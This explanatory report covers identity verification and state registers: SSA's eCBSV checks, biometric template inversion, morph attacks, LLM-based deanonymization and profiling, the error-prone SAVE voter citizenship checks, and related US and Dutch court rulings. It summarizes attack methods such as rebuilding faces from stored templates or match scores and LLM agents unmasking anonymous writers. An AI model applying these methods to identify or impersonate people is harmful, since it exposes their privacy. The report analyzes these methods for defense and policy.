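Synthetic identities like Sam depend on lenders being unable to check with the state who a number belongs to. In 2017 Auriemma complained that the Social Security Administration barred lenders from cross-checking numbers with its records. A paper-based service had existed since 2008, but it required the holder's written consent and suited few online applications. A 2018 law ordered an electronic version, which the agency built as the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service (eCBSV).

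The bank sends a name, birth date and Social Security number, with the holder's signed or electronic consent on file. According to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, the agency answers "yes" or "no" and adds a note if its records list the holder as dead. For Sam the answer would be "no", because the number belongs to a child with a different name and birth date.

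A yes-or-no answer is enough because the bank already has the details the applicant typed and only needs to know whether they belong together. A service like eCBSV would have refused most of the Danish thief's lookups, and a "yes" would only have confirmed details the thief already had.

The check is cheap. The smallest subscription costs $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 queries, or 51 cents each. At that price, a bank breaks even if one check in 29,000 prevents a $15,000 loss. Large users pay about 3 cents per check. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* reports 21 participating companies and 58 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year. Some participants run checks for many banks. The agency lowered its estimate of the service's paperwork burden because there had been fewer verifications.

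Banks can also check how much history an applicant has. The Boston Fed points out that real people leave long trails of old email addresses, utility bills and fishing licenses, which AI can search for. This method catches fake identities that eCBSV can't, but it requires banks to gather far more data about every applicant, and it disadvantages immigrants and young people with short histories. Checking one narrow fact against the register is clearly better for data minimization.

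At the request of the companies that use it, the service recently began reporting which detail failed to match when it answers "no". This helps a bank tell a typing error from a fake, but it also helps anyone who is guessing, because they can correct one detail at a time instead of getting all three right at once. The agency forbids participants from passing this information to the number holder, but a dishonest employee or an intruder using a participant's account could still read it. The agency doesn't see the consent forms as queries arrive, and relies on outside accountants who review each participant at the start and then generally once every five years.

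The Social Security Administration's *eCBSV User Agreement* states that a "yes" from the service is not proof of identity. An impostor with stolen register data would pass the check, so eCBSV may push some fraudsters from inventing people to impersonating real ones.

The answers are also only as accurate as the register. A service like this in Brazil would have confirmed the false identity of Gerhard Wittich. If the Social Security Administration has marked a living person as dead, the service will report that person as dead to every bank that checks.

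## Stolen faces and fingerprints

Services like eCBSV check an applicant's details, and many organizations use a face or fingerprint to check that the applicant is the person those details belong to. A leak of the CPR or Numident would not include biometrics, so stealing them as well could help an impostor pass both checks.

### What a biometric system stores

A biometric system can store the image of a face or finger, the template that software computes from it, or both. Keeping the image lets the operator compute new templates after changing software, and lets a person look at a disputed match. Keeping only the template saves space and for a long time seemed much safer.

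A fingerprint template is usually a list of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, with the position and direction of each. A face template is a list of numbers, often 512, that a neural network computes from a photo. Face matchers, the programs that compute and compare these templates, typically measure the cosine similarity of two templates x and y:

s = (x · y) ÷ (|x| |y|)

The result, s, is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. The system accepts a person if s is above a set threshold.

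Neither kind of template looks like a body part, and computing one discards most of the image. *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (Wijewardena, Grosz and colleagues, 2022) reports that until the early 2000s, experts believed nobody could reconstruct a fingerprint from its minutiae. The NIST bulletin's assurance about stored samples reflects the same belief.

The belief was wrong partly because a thief doesn't need the lost detail. A face matcher's threshold has to allow for aging, poor light and new haircuts, so any image whose template is similar enough will pass. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimated that four open-source face matchers need a similarity of only 0.52 to 0.55 to limit false matches to one in a million.

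### Rebuilding a face from its template

In template inversion, a trained model turns a template back into an image. The attacker runs public photos through a matcher to get pairs of photos and templates, then trains a model to reconstruct each photo from its template. Many recent versions use an existing AI generator of realistic faces and train only a small network to convert templates into the generator's inputs.

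Researchers can rebuild fingerprints from stored templates. In 2022, Wijewardena and colleagues rebuilt prints from only their minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and tested them on a standard NIST collection at a setting that accepts one stranger in 10,000. A commercial matcher accepted about 100% of the rebuilt prints when it compared them with the original print, and 98.3% when it compared them with another impression of the same finger. It accepted fewer than 1% of prints rebuilt from templates computed by a neural network, although the network that had made the templates accepted 86%.

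Older methods of reconstructing faces from templates had a similar limit, because each worked only on templates from the matcher it was trained on. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on five types of template, with a component that estimates which type it has received. The model did far worse on unfamiliar types than on familiar ones, but still far better than earlier methods did on unfamiliar types. Matchers accepted the faces from those earlier methods about 0.1% of the time, no more often than they would accept a stranger's. The training and testing of the new model ran on a single consumer graphics card.

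*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) tested rebuilt faces on four matchers other than the one that had produced the template. The system takes 2.6 seconds per face, so one graphics card could rebuild 8.8 million faces, the number of people in the Danish theft, in about nine months.

| Experiment | Test photos | Matcher | Threshold | Rebuilt faces accepted |
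|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | LFW (13,233 photos from the web) | Five types used in training | 0.1% of strangers accepted | 88–99% |
| Shen and colleagues | LFW | Six types not used in training | 0.1% of strangers accepted | 25–37% |
| Han and colleagues | CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) | Four matchers, averaged | 1% of strangers accepted | 68–84% |
| Kim and colleagues | LFW | Amazon Rekognition | Confidence score of 99 out of 100 | 92.8% |
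| Kim and colleagues | LFW | Three open-source matchers | One stranger in a million accepted | 33–89% |

Shen and colleagues' figures come from comparing each rebuilt face with the photo used to make its template. Against a different photo of the same person, acceptance fell to 41–57% for familiar template types and 15–17% for unfamiliar ones. An impostor would face an easier comparison at the organization that lost the templates than at a bank with its own photo.

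No criminal is publicly known to have used template inversion. A thief who has a name can often find a photo online with much less effort. The technique matters most for people who keep their faces off the internet, and for agencies that deleted the original images because they thought templates were harmless.

### Attacks that need no stolen template

Kim and colleagues rebuilt people's faces without stealing their templates. Many face recognition services report how closely a submitted photo matches the person on file. Each score gives some information about the stored template, and the researchers needed 100 scores per person to estimate it. Earlier attacks of this kind needed thousands of scores or failed at strict settings. This one succeeded at a confidence score of 99, the minimum Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

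The rebuilt faces often looked unlike the person, so a human checker might have rejected them. The researchers also sent their images straight to the service, without using a camera. The method suits an attack on chosen individuals better than one on a population, because covering a register of 8.8 million people would take 880 million queries, or about 630 days at the pace of the September theft in Denmark.

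The simplest fix is to hide the score, but Kim and colleagues note that insiders may still see it. Changing how the matcher arranges its templates can also help, and one such design cut the attack's success rate to 0.13%.

A service that answers only "yes" or "no" reveals much less, but it still leaks some information. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes rebuilding templates almost perfectly from such answers, even when the system kept the templates encrypted. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reports that the attack works whatever method protects the template, and that a pretrained face model cut the number of queries by more than 80%. The attacker still needs many attempts against one person, so limiting failed attempts should stop most of these attacks.

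### One photo that matches two people

Besides stealing real faces from a register, attackers can add false ones through morphing, in which software blends photos of two people into one picture that resembles both. If one of them applies for a passport with the picture, the passport office issues a genuine document that either can use. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that both border guards and face recognition systems are likely to find enough resemblance to let either traveler through, especially if the two share sex, age and race.

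Phone apps can make morphs, and AI can make very good ones. *Arc2Morph* (2026) uses a generator that draws faces from templates, the technology behind template inversion. On one test set, 98.7% of its morphs fooled all three commercial matchers tested. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading matchers miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but have become little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs.

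NIST has also tested software that looks for morphs. In its 2020 tests, detectors working from a single photo generally missed more than 88% of morphs (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*). The table gives the best results since then for detectors that wrongly flag about one genuine photo in 100.

| What the detector examines | Morphs caught |
|---|---|
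| The suspect photo alone, from morphing software the detector has trained on (NIST, 2025) | Up to 100% |
| The suspect photo alone, from unfamiliar software (NIST, 2025) | Can fall well below 40% |
| The suspect photo and a second, genuine one (NIST, 2025) | 72–90% |
| The suspect photo and a database with one genuine photo per person (NIST, 2022) | 77% if only the applicant is in it, 92% if both people are |

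New AI tools keep producing unfamiliar morphs, so the second row is probably the best guide to how a single-photo detector will perform in practice. Even the two-photo detectors would be hard to use at a busy border. Suppose one traveler in 10,000 carried a morphed passport (an invented figure, since nobody knows how common morphs are). Among a million travelers, a detector that catches 72% of morphs would find 72 of the 100 and flag about 10,000 honest people, or roughly 140 for every morph it found.

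Searching the whole photo database exposes morphs because a morph tends to match two people strongly. But it requires a central collection of faces open to one-to-many search. Ngan and Grother prefer to keep morphs out by controlling how the photo is taken. If the passport office takes the picture itself, an applicant cannot submit a morph, and the state needs no additional data about anyone.

### The thefts in the United States, Estonia and India

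In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, discovered that intruders had stolen background investigation files on 21.5 million people. It first estimated that the intruders had also taken the fingerprints of about 1.1 million of them. In September analysts found previously unexamined archived records, and OPM (2015) raised the figure to about 5.6 million. Since OPM needed three months to count the stolen fingerprints, it probably did not know how many it held.

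Nobody has publicly linked those prints to a fraud, and AI played no reported part in the theft. A foreign intelligence service could compare them with visitors' fingerprints, without faking anything, and might recognize an American official traveling under a false name. Ordinary matching software has been able to make such comparisons for decades.

In July 2021, an Estonian suspect used forged digital certificates and a flaw in a photo service to download 286,438 document photos, about one for every five residents, according to *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* by RIA, the state authority that ran the service. The service let people fetch their own passport photo, and the hacker already had the victims' names and ID codes, according to Postimees' *Hacker gains access to hundreds of thousands of document photos*.

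The hacker spread the downloads across 9,000 internet addresses, so a limit on downloads per address would not have stopped them. Even so, The Baltic Times' *Hundreds of thousands of ID photos illegally downloaded in Estonia* (2021) reports that an outside company, SK ID Solutions, noticed a rise in queries on July 16. RIA closed the service on July 21, after additional monitoring revealed the mass download.

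RIA (2021) told the victims that they did not need new documents or photos. Its head, Margus Noormaa, said in ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos* that nobody could access a state e-service with only a photo, name and ID code. That was reasonable, because Estonians log in with ID cards or phone-based equivalents instead of their faces. People whose banks accept a selfie as identification have more reason to worry, since software can now animate a face from one photo. There is no sign that AI helped with the theft, and RIA saw no reason to think that anyone had misused the photos further.

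In India, criminals have used copied fingerprints to steal money. The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people, often in rural areas, do basic banking through a local operator with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. Thieves found both on land deeds that state governments had put online. In a 2022 case near Hyderabad, a gang collected the names, Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints of more than 10,000 people from one land registration portal, and police seized 2,500 copied prints, according to Biometric Update. In Kolkata, three police cyber units recorded 37 such cases in August 2023 alone, according to BOOM. MediaNama (2023) describes a flaw in West Bengal's land registry website that let people extract the deeds.

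Police in Bengaluru arrested seven people over more than 120 such crimes. They had reportedly sold fingerprint data for at least 5,000 rupees, about $60, per set (Biometric Update). Buyers must have expected to take more than that from the average victim, so a working fingerprint is worth far more than an ID number alone.

AI had no reported role in these frauds either. The thieves made physical copies of scanned prints, and scanners in Karnataka accepted the copies because they did not check for a living finger, according to Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*. The authority that runs Aadhaar says that nobody has compromised its central database. That may well be true, but it did not protect the victims, who had used the same fingers to sign their land deeds and access their bank accounts.

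### Liveness checks

India's Aadhaar authority later used AI for defense, introducing a machine-learning check that uses both a fingerprint's image and its minutiae to spot copies. The Reserve Bank of India then ordered stricter controls on the payment system, in force since January 1, 2026 (KPMG, 2025).

A liveness check of this kind would probably have stopped many of the Indian frauds. It checks only what reaches the sensor, so it is weaker against an injected image and does not stop a spy agency from identifying people. It may also become less effective. Han and colleagues note that anti-spoofing software easily rejects the blurry faces that older inversion methods produced, but newer generators produce much sharper ones.

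### Templates that an agency can cancel

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 covers the protection of stored biometrics. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) lists the properties that protected templates should have under the standard. Nobody should be able to reconstruct a face or fingerprint from a protected template, or match one person's templates across two databases. The operator should be able to cancel a stolen template and issue another from the same face, and protection should not make matching worse.

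One common method scrambles each template with a secret key. After a theft, the operator changes the key and the old template stops working. Han and colleagues tested three such schemes by training their inversion model on protected templates. When everyone shared one key under MLP-Hash, matchers accepted 55–82% of the rebuilt faces. PolyProtect and SlerpFace did better. Three of the four matchers accepted at most 15% of the faces, but the fourth, a lightweight one, accepted 50% and 79%, respectively. PolyProtect used a separate key for each person, which may explain part of its advantage over MLP-Hash, though the schemes differ in other ways. The test used a loose matching threshold, so a bank with stricter settings would accept fewer of the faces.

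Splitting an unprotected template between servers gives only partial protection. Han and colleagues' model still recovered the general structure of the face when half of the template's numbers were missing.

Reissuing templates carries its own risk. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who combines several protected versions of one person's template to recover the original. Each reissue creates another version, so repeated thefts from a register would give an attacker more versions to combine.

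Encryption offers stronger protection in theory. In *IDFace* (2025), a server searches face templates while they remain encrypted, and a separate machine holds the secret key. A thief who copies the encrypted database gets what looks like random data. An insider with access to both machines could still decrypt all the templates, and an intruder who gets into enough administrator accounts might be able to as well.

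### Comparing on a card or phone

Another approach is to store each person's biometric template only on their card instead of in a central database. The card does the comparison and outputs only a yes or no. Phones that unlock with a face or finger usually work similarly. A thief then has to steal devices one at a time, which reduces N, the number of records in a theft, to one.

Cards have little computing power, so matching a face on the card can be less accurate. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) tests face templates of 64 and 128 bits. At a setting that lets in one stranger in 1,000, the 64-bit version accepted only 71% of genuine comparisons, and the 128-bit version 66%. These figures are rough because the test covered only 55 people, but a pension office could not turn away three in ten rightful holders. Larger templates or fingerprints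 might do better.

The design also protects people only if the issuing office deletes its own copy after making the card. Anyone who loses a card then has to enrol again and prove who they are by some other means. Deletion also rules out deduplication, because the office can't compare a new applicant with templates that exist only on other people's cards. A state that wants both this protection and deduplication could keep a central set of encrypted templates for enrolment alone, cut off from everyday checks, and use the cards for everything else.

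## Profiling by linking registers

Linking registers can expose information about a whole population without impersonation, whereas a thief who steals a biometric template can impersonate only one person at a time. The state is usually best placed to link registers because it already holds them.

### From separate files to a profile

A tax office records what a resident earns, a health service records which medicines they collect, and a population register lists who lives at the same address. If all three files carry the same identifier, one database query joins them into a single row per person. The query needs no judgment because it only matches identical numbers.

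Linking registers can reveal facts that no office recorded. If a woman changes her address, her child's school and her tax status in the same month, she has probably left her partner.

Giving each database its own encoded number for each person, as the United Nations guidelines recommend, makes linking harder, but ordinary details can still link many records. If Denmark's six million residents were spread evenly over 100 years of birth dates, each date would have about 164 people, or 82 of each sex. Denmark has 98 municipalities, so each combination of birth date, sex and municipality would match fewer than one person on average, though several in Copenhagen. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that zip code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

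### Matching records without a common number

The classic statistical method for matching such records, named after Fellegi and Sunter, compares two records field by field. For each field, it estimates how much more likely agreement is if the records describe one person than if they describe two. Agreement on sex only about doubles the odds that the records describe the same person, because two strangers match by chance about half the time, while agreement on an exact birth date multiplies those odds by tens of thousands.

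Linking registers works badly when two offices write the same fact differently. One file may say "South Ozone Park" and another "New York City". Language models have learned from ordinary text that the first is a neighborhood of the second, and *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses this knowledge to match records without any training examples. The method turns each record into a line of text, retrieves the likeliest candidates from the other file and then ranks them. On test sets of person names, city names, organizations and other records, it equaled or beat methods that need many hand-labeled pairs. It runs locally with open-source models and finishes typical jobs in minutes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that removing the step that converts text into a single alphabet reduces the method's accuracy only slightly, even when the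 two files use different scripts. These are research datasets, and a national register would contain far more people with similar names.

Poor matching can do harm at that scale. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that more than 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in California, New Jersey, Nevada and Pennsylvania. It did not publish its method. *Fact-checking the Trump administration's count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026) quotes the elections expert David Becker, who had heard from a White House official that the department used commercial data. Becker said such data lacks Social Security and driver's license numbers, which would create "a lot of false matches". The California count was about 0.8% of the state's registered voters, roughly 40 times the share flagged elsewhere by a government tool that can match on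 Social Security numbers. California's large immigrant population alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Earlier lists of this kind shrank when officials checked them. In 2012, Florida started with a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens, then cut it to 2,600 names, then to 198 and finally to 85.

### Putting a name to anonymous text

Language models can also identify who wrote an anonymous text. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

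Their second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 forum users. One model summarized each user's posts, a search step picked the 100 summaries most similar to each profile, and stronger models chose one or declined to answer. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. A method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1%. The search step alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from models reasoning about the shortlist.

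A larger pool of candidates gives less protection than one might expect. At a looser setting, where 90% of its answers were correct, the system found 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extrapolating this trend suggests it would find about 45% among a million and 27% among 100 million, although nobody has tested it at those sizes.

These rates would probably be lower for cautious users, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying hard to hide. Every person in the second experiment also had an account to find, whereas a real search would include many people with none, each of whom could be wrongly matched. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models do the work much more cheaply than a skilled investigator, not that they notice more.

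Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether removing names prevents people from being identified. They built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interviewee was. The best of 15 model setups, including two that anyone can download, identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Some models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

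Wen and Li then masked names, places and organizations in a sample of interviews where at least one model could identify the person interviewed. In 85.3% of them, at least one model still could. An instruction to respect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where the model withheld the name, its search had already found the name. An official who wanted it could presumably read it in the search log.

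Neither team tested state files, and people who hold public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit leave more traces online than most people. But caseworkers' notes, asylum interviews and police reports contain similar details about jobs, places and events. An agency that deletes names from such files before sharing them should not assume that the files are anonymous.

### Traits that nobody recorded

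A model can also guess facts that a person never disclosed. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers traits such as age, income and occupation by connecting clues in someone's posts. It was right 86.7% of the time on a benchmark covering eight traits, where other language-model profilers did slightly better, and 84.6% of the time on a second dataset. The system also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses, so an investigator can check the guesses and a user could learn which few posts to delete.

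An accuracy of 87% is good enough for advertising but worrying in a government file. If the system did equally well on the 8.8 million people in the Danish theft, it would fill in about 70 million traits and get more than nine million wrong. People can't correct entries they don't know exist. Researchers have paid less attention to this kind of inference than to other privacy risks. *Position* (2025) found that it accounts for only 5.8% of published work on the privacy of language models.

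A clerk who spent one hour per person would need about 5,000 working years to profile 8.8 million people. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used would cost between $9 million and $35 million, at $1 to $4 per person. A government could easily pay that, but a thief with the 50-cent break-even of the earlier example would lose money.

### How SAVE checks a voter

The best-documented recent case of a state linking its registers is SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, which uses no AI as far as public accounts show. It began as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Its old design made mass searches of voters impractical because officials had to pay for searches, run them one at a time, and enter the number that DHS assigns to an immigrant, which voter registration forms don't ask for.

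In 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records, made it free for states and opened it to bulk searches. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), which let the program continue while the case over its legality goes on, describes what happens to a voter's data:

1. A state or local agency uploads details such as the voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number.
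2. SAVE automatically passes them to the Social Security Administration, which searches its databases for a match.
3. The Social Security Administration sends its results to DHS, including the person's full name, birth date, full Social Security number and citizenship status.
4. SAVE tells the agency that the person is a citizen or asks for more information. If it still can't confirm citizenship, the agency must ask the voter for proof.

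The third step is the weak point for data minimization. A state may upload only the last four digits of a Social Security number, but DHS then receives all nine. By contrast, the eCBSV service checks the same register but gives banks only a yes or no.

Voters whom SAVE flags as noncitizens are also referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation, according to Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs the program. The Texas Tribune (2026), which investigated SAVE with ProPublica, reported that he said this at a conference.

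### Why the citizenship field is unreliable

Social Security records were never meant to be a list of citizens. The League of Women Voters, a plaintiff in the case, says the agency has admitted that its citizenship data is incomplete for people born before 1981 and for naturalized citizens. Putterman (2026) explains in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* that many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and that the agency has historically relied on them to report the change in person. Someone who never did so can remain listed as a noncitizen for life.

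Children's records are another common source of error. A child with a green card may become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalizes, without anyone updating the child's record. The Washington Times (2026) reports that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, lists this among the most common errors, along with errors involving people who were born abroad as citizens and never obtained an official record of their citizenship.

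If Social Security's file doesn't show that a voter is a citizen, DHS searches other databases. The Texas Tribune found that DHS could not search some of the most accurate records, which are its own, without the person's DHS immigration number, and staff can't always find that number. Language models might help by matching records that have no number in common, though that is an inference. They would not help where every file is out of date.

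USCIS also checks some cases by hand. The accuracy rate it reports to Congress covers only those checks, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the bulk searches are.

### Documented errors

The first states to try the new tool quickly found mistakes. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, saw that a member of her staff had helped one of them register at his naturalization ceremony. The state later cut the county's list to 33. In St. Louis County, the list fell from 691 names to 133, partly because DHS had obtained passport data after the first search. Before anyone had confirmed the results, Missouri had told local officials to temporarily block flagged voters from voting. The election board in the city of St. Louis declined on its lawyer's advice.

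Texas checked its list of more than 18 million voters and announced 2,724 potential noncitizens. The state sent the names to counties without checking them against its driver's license records, which often held proof of citizenship. Of the 84 people flagged in Denton County, 12 proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The other 58 cases remained unclear. At least 14% of the flags in the county were therefore wrong, and the rate was 46% among the 26 resolved cases.

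Some voters lost their registration. Anthony Nel, born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalized. Texas flagged him, and his county removed him from the rolls when he did not answer a letter in time. He got back on the rolls by showing a renewed passport, Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study in December 2026. According to *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026), the study found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that at least 22% of those flagged were citizens. The true share is probably higher, because a citizen who ignores the letter isn't counted as an error.

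### Why accurate checks still produce false flags

Like a search for morphed passports, a search for noncitizens on voter rolls looks for something rare, so even an accurate check produces many false flags. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe SAVE. Among a million registered voters, 100 are noncitizens. A check catches 99% of noncitizens and wrongly flags 0.5% of citizens. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 noncitizens and about 5,000 of the 999,900 citizens. The chance that a flagged voter really is a noncitizen is

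99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

Catching the last noncitizen would barely change this result. The result depends almost entirely on how often the check flags citizens, as the table shows for the same million voters.

| Citizens wrongly flagged | False flags | True flags | Chance that a flagged voter is a noncitizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.004% | 40 | 99 | 71% |

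SAVE seems to belong near the bottom row. Flagging 0.018% of a million voters gives 180 names, of which 22%, or about 40, are citizens flagged by mistake. That is 0.004% of everyone checked, a rate more than 100 times better than the first row's, but at least one flag in five is still wrong. Noncitizens may also be rarer than the example assumes. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, report that Utah searched more than two million voter records and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones, or about 26 per million.

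One in five of the few voters whom SAVE flagged were misidentified, according to the study reported in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). The article misstates this as "at least one in five American voters", which would be tens of millions of people. Nearly all the documented errors involve people born abroad, so a naturalized citizen's risk of being wrongly flagged is several times the average.

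### The case for matching

States usually ask people registering to vote to swear that they are citizens, and rarely ask for proof. Election officials in many states have long wanted better federal data to check these claims. States' own checks have gone badly; in 2019, for example, Texas abandoned a search of state data that had misidentified thousands of citizens as possible noncitizens.

SAVE can also spare voters paperwork. By the study's figures, it flagged fewer than 0.1% of the people it checked, and the rest did not have to find a birth certificate. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) argues that clean data would remove the need for the document checks that some members of Congress want to impose on everyone. SAVE has also found real mistakes, such as the 14 people whom Denton County's workers should not have registered.

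Broderick defends SAVE by saying that it only reports whether it can verify a person's citizenship, and that states decide what to do next. That is a fair description of the design, but Missouri suspended voters before checking the results. Friedman, the study's lead author, concludes that SAVE can confirm most voters' citizenship and that officials need to vet its noncitizen results with other information. The evidence supports using SAVE that way, but it does not support removing people from the rolls because SAVE flagged them and they didn't answer a letter.

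### AI over pooled data in the United States

Reports of US agencies applying AI to pooled data concern immigration enforcement. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting and tracking people to deport. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps potential targets, compiles a file on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees the Medicaid insurance program. A simple formula could produce such a score, so it is unclear from the report how much ELITE relies on AI.

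Wired reported the same month that ICE was using a language model to summarize tips from the public. This is a clear case of a government using AI to process free text, but the text came from tips rather than registers. Neither report describes a model inferring traits for a whole population from linked identity records.

### The Dutch risk system

The Netherlands went further toward automated profiling of residents, and a court stopped it. SyRI, from the Dutch for "system risk indication", was a legal framework that let municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies pool their data to look for fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including income, debts, housing, education and benefits. An intermediary replaced names with codes, joined the files and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model selected, and government analysts decided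 which of them to report as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell people that their data had been used this way.

On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people the system had scored could check the state's claim that the system did no self-learning.

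The court was also concerned that the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. If investigators look for fraud only in poor neighborhoods, they will find it only there, and the results can seem to confirm the choice. The court ruled on the legislation rather than individual cases, so it did not establish that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Unlike flagged voters in Texas, who at least received a letter, a Dutch resident with a high risk score might never have known there was anything to contest.

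## United States rulings on pooled federal data

The Dutch judges struck down a law that let the government pool data. In the United States, plaintiffs usually accuse agencies of ignoring restrictions on pooling that Congress imposed half a century ago. Three recent lawsuits concern DOGE's access to Social Security records, the overhaul of SAVE, and the Justice Department's collection of state voter rolls. The government lost both cases in which a trial judge reached a final judgment. In two of the three, though, the Supreme Court let it keep using the data during the litigation.

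### What the statutes require

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data center that would combine federal agencies' files on individuals, probably indexed by Social Security number. A public outcry and congressional hearings ended the proposal, as federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, partly to stop agencies from building the same thing piece by piece.

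The act's main rule bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The most relevant exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, a requirement that is the American form of purpose limitation. The agency must also publish a notice explaining whose records a system holds, where they come from and who may see them, and give the public at least 30 days to comment before a new use begins. Agencies must also keep records secure and accurate enough to be fair to the people in them.

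By 1988 agencies were comparing whole files by computer, and that year Congress passed a law regulating the practice. An agency now needs a written agreement before it discloses records for a matching program with another federal, state or local body. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless a law requires it or the match can't work otherwise. Congress also wrote that nothing in the law authorizes a national data bank that merges agencies' files. This is weaker than a ban because another law could still authorize one.

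The Social Security Act has its own confidentiality clause, which forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that they obtain or hold under any law enacted on or after October 1, 1990. The government later emphasized that date.

The Privacy Act lets people sue for damages or to correct their own records, but it gives them no general right to stop an unlawful disclosure. Plaintiffs therefore sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to vacate (cancel) unlawful agency decisions. The government argues that Congress limited the Privacy Act's remedies on purpose and that plaintiffs may not use the other law to get around those limits. Sooknanan rejected that argument, citing a 1988 appeals court decision that had allowed such a suit.

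### Final judgments and interim orders

An interim order decides only what happens until a court rules on the merits, which means deciding whether the government broke the law. The most common kind in these cases is a stay, which suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal. Judges grant stays partly by predicting who will win, and they can be wrong.

| Date | Case | Court | Result | Kind of ruling |
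|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AFSCME v. SSA | Supreme Court | DOGE regains access | Interim |
| November 17, 2025 | League of Women Voters v. DHS | Trial court, Washington | The new SAVE keeps running | Interim |
| June 22, 2026 | League of Women Voters v. DHS | Trial court, Washington | The new SAVE is unlawful | Merits |
| July 7, 2026 | Florida v. DHS | Trial court, Florida | Four states get the new SAVE back | Enforcement of a settlement |
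| September 4, 2026 | League of Women Voters v. DHS | D.C. Circuit | The June judgment stays in force | Interim |
| September 25, 2026 | League of Women Voters v. DHS | Supreme Court | The new SAVE resumes during the appeal | Interim |
| October 9, 2026 | Common Cause v. DOJ | Trial court, Washington | The voter roll policy is unlawful | Merits |
| November 2, 2026 | Common Cause v. DOJ | Trial court, Washington | The October ruling stays in force | Interim |

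Sooknanan issued both merits rulings. They are detailed, but they are one trial judge's reading of the law.

### DOGE and the Social Security records

Two unions, including the public employees' union AFSCME, and the Alliance for Retired Americans sued the SSA in Maryland. On March 20, 2025, the judge temporarily barred the DOGE team from accessing personal data, and in April replaced that order with a longer-lasting injunction.

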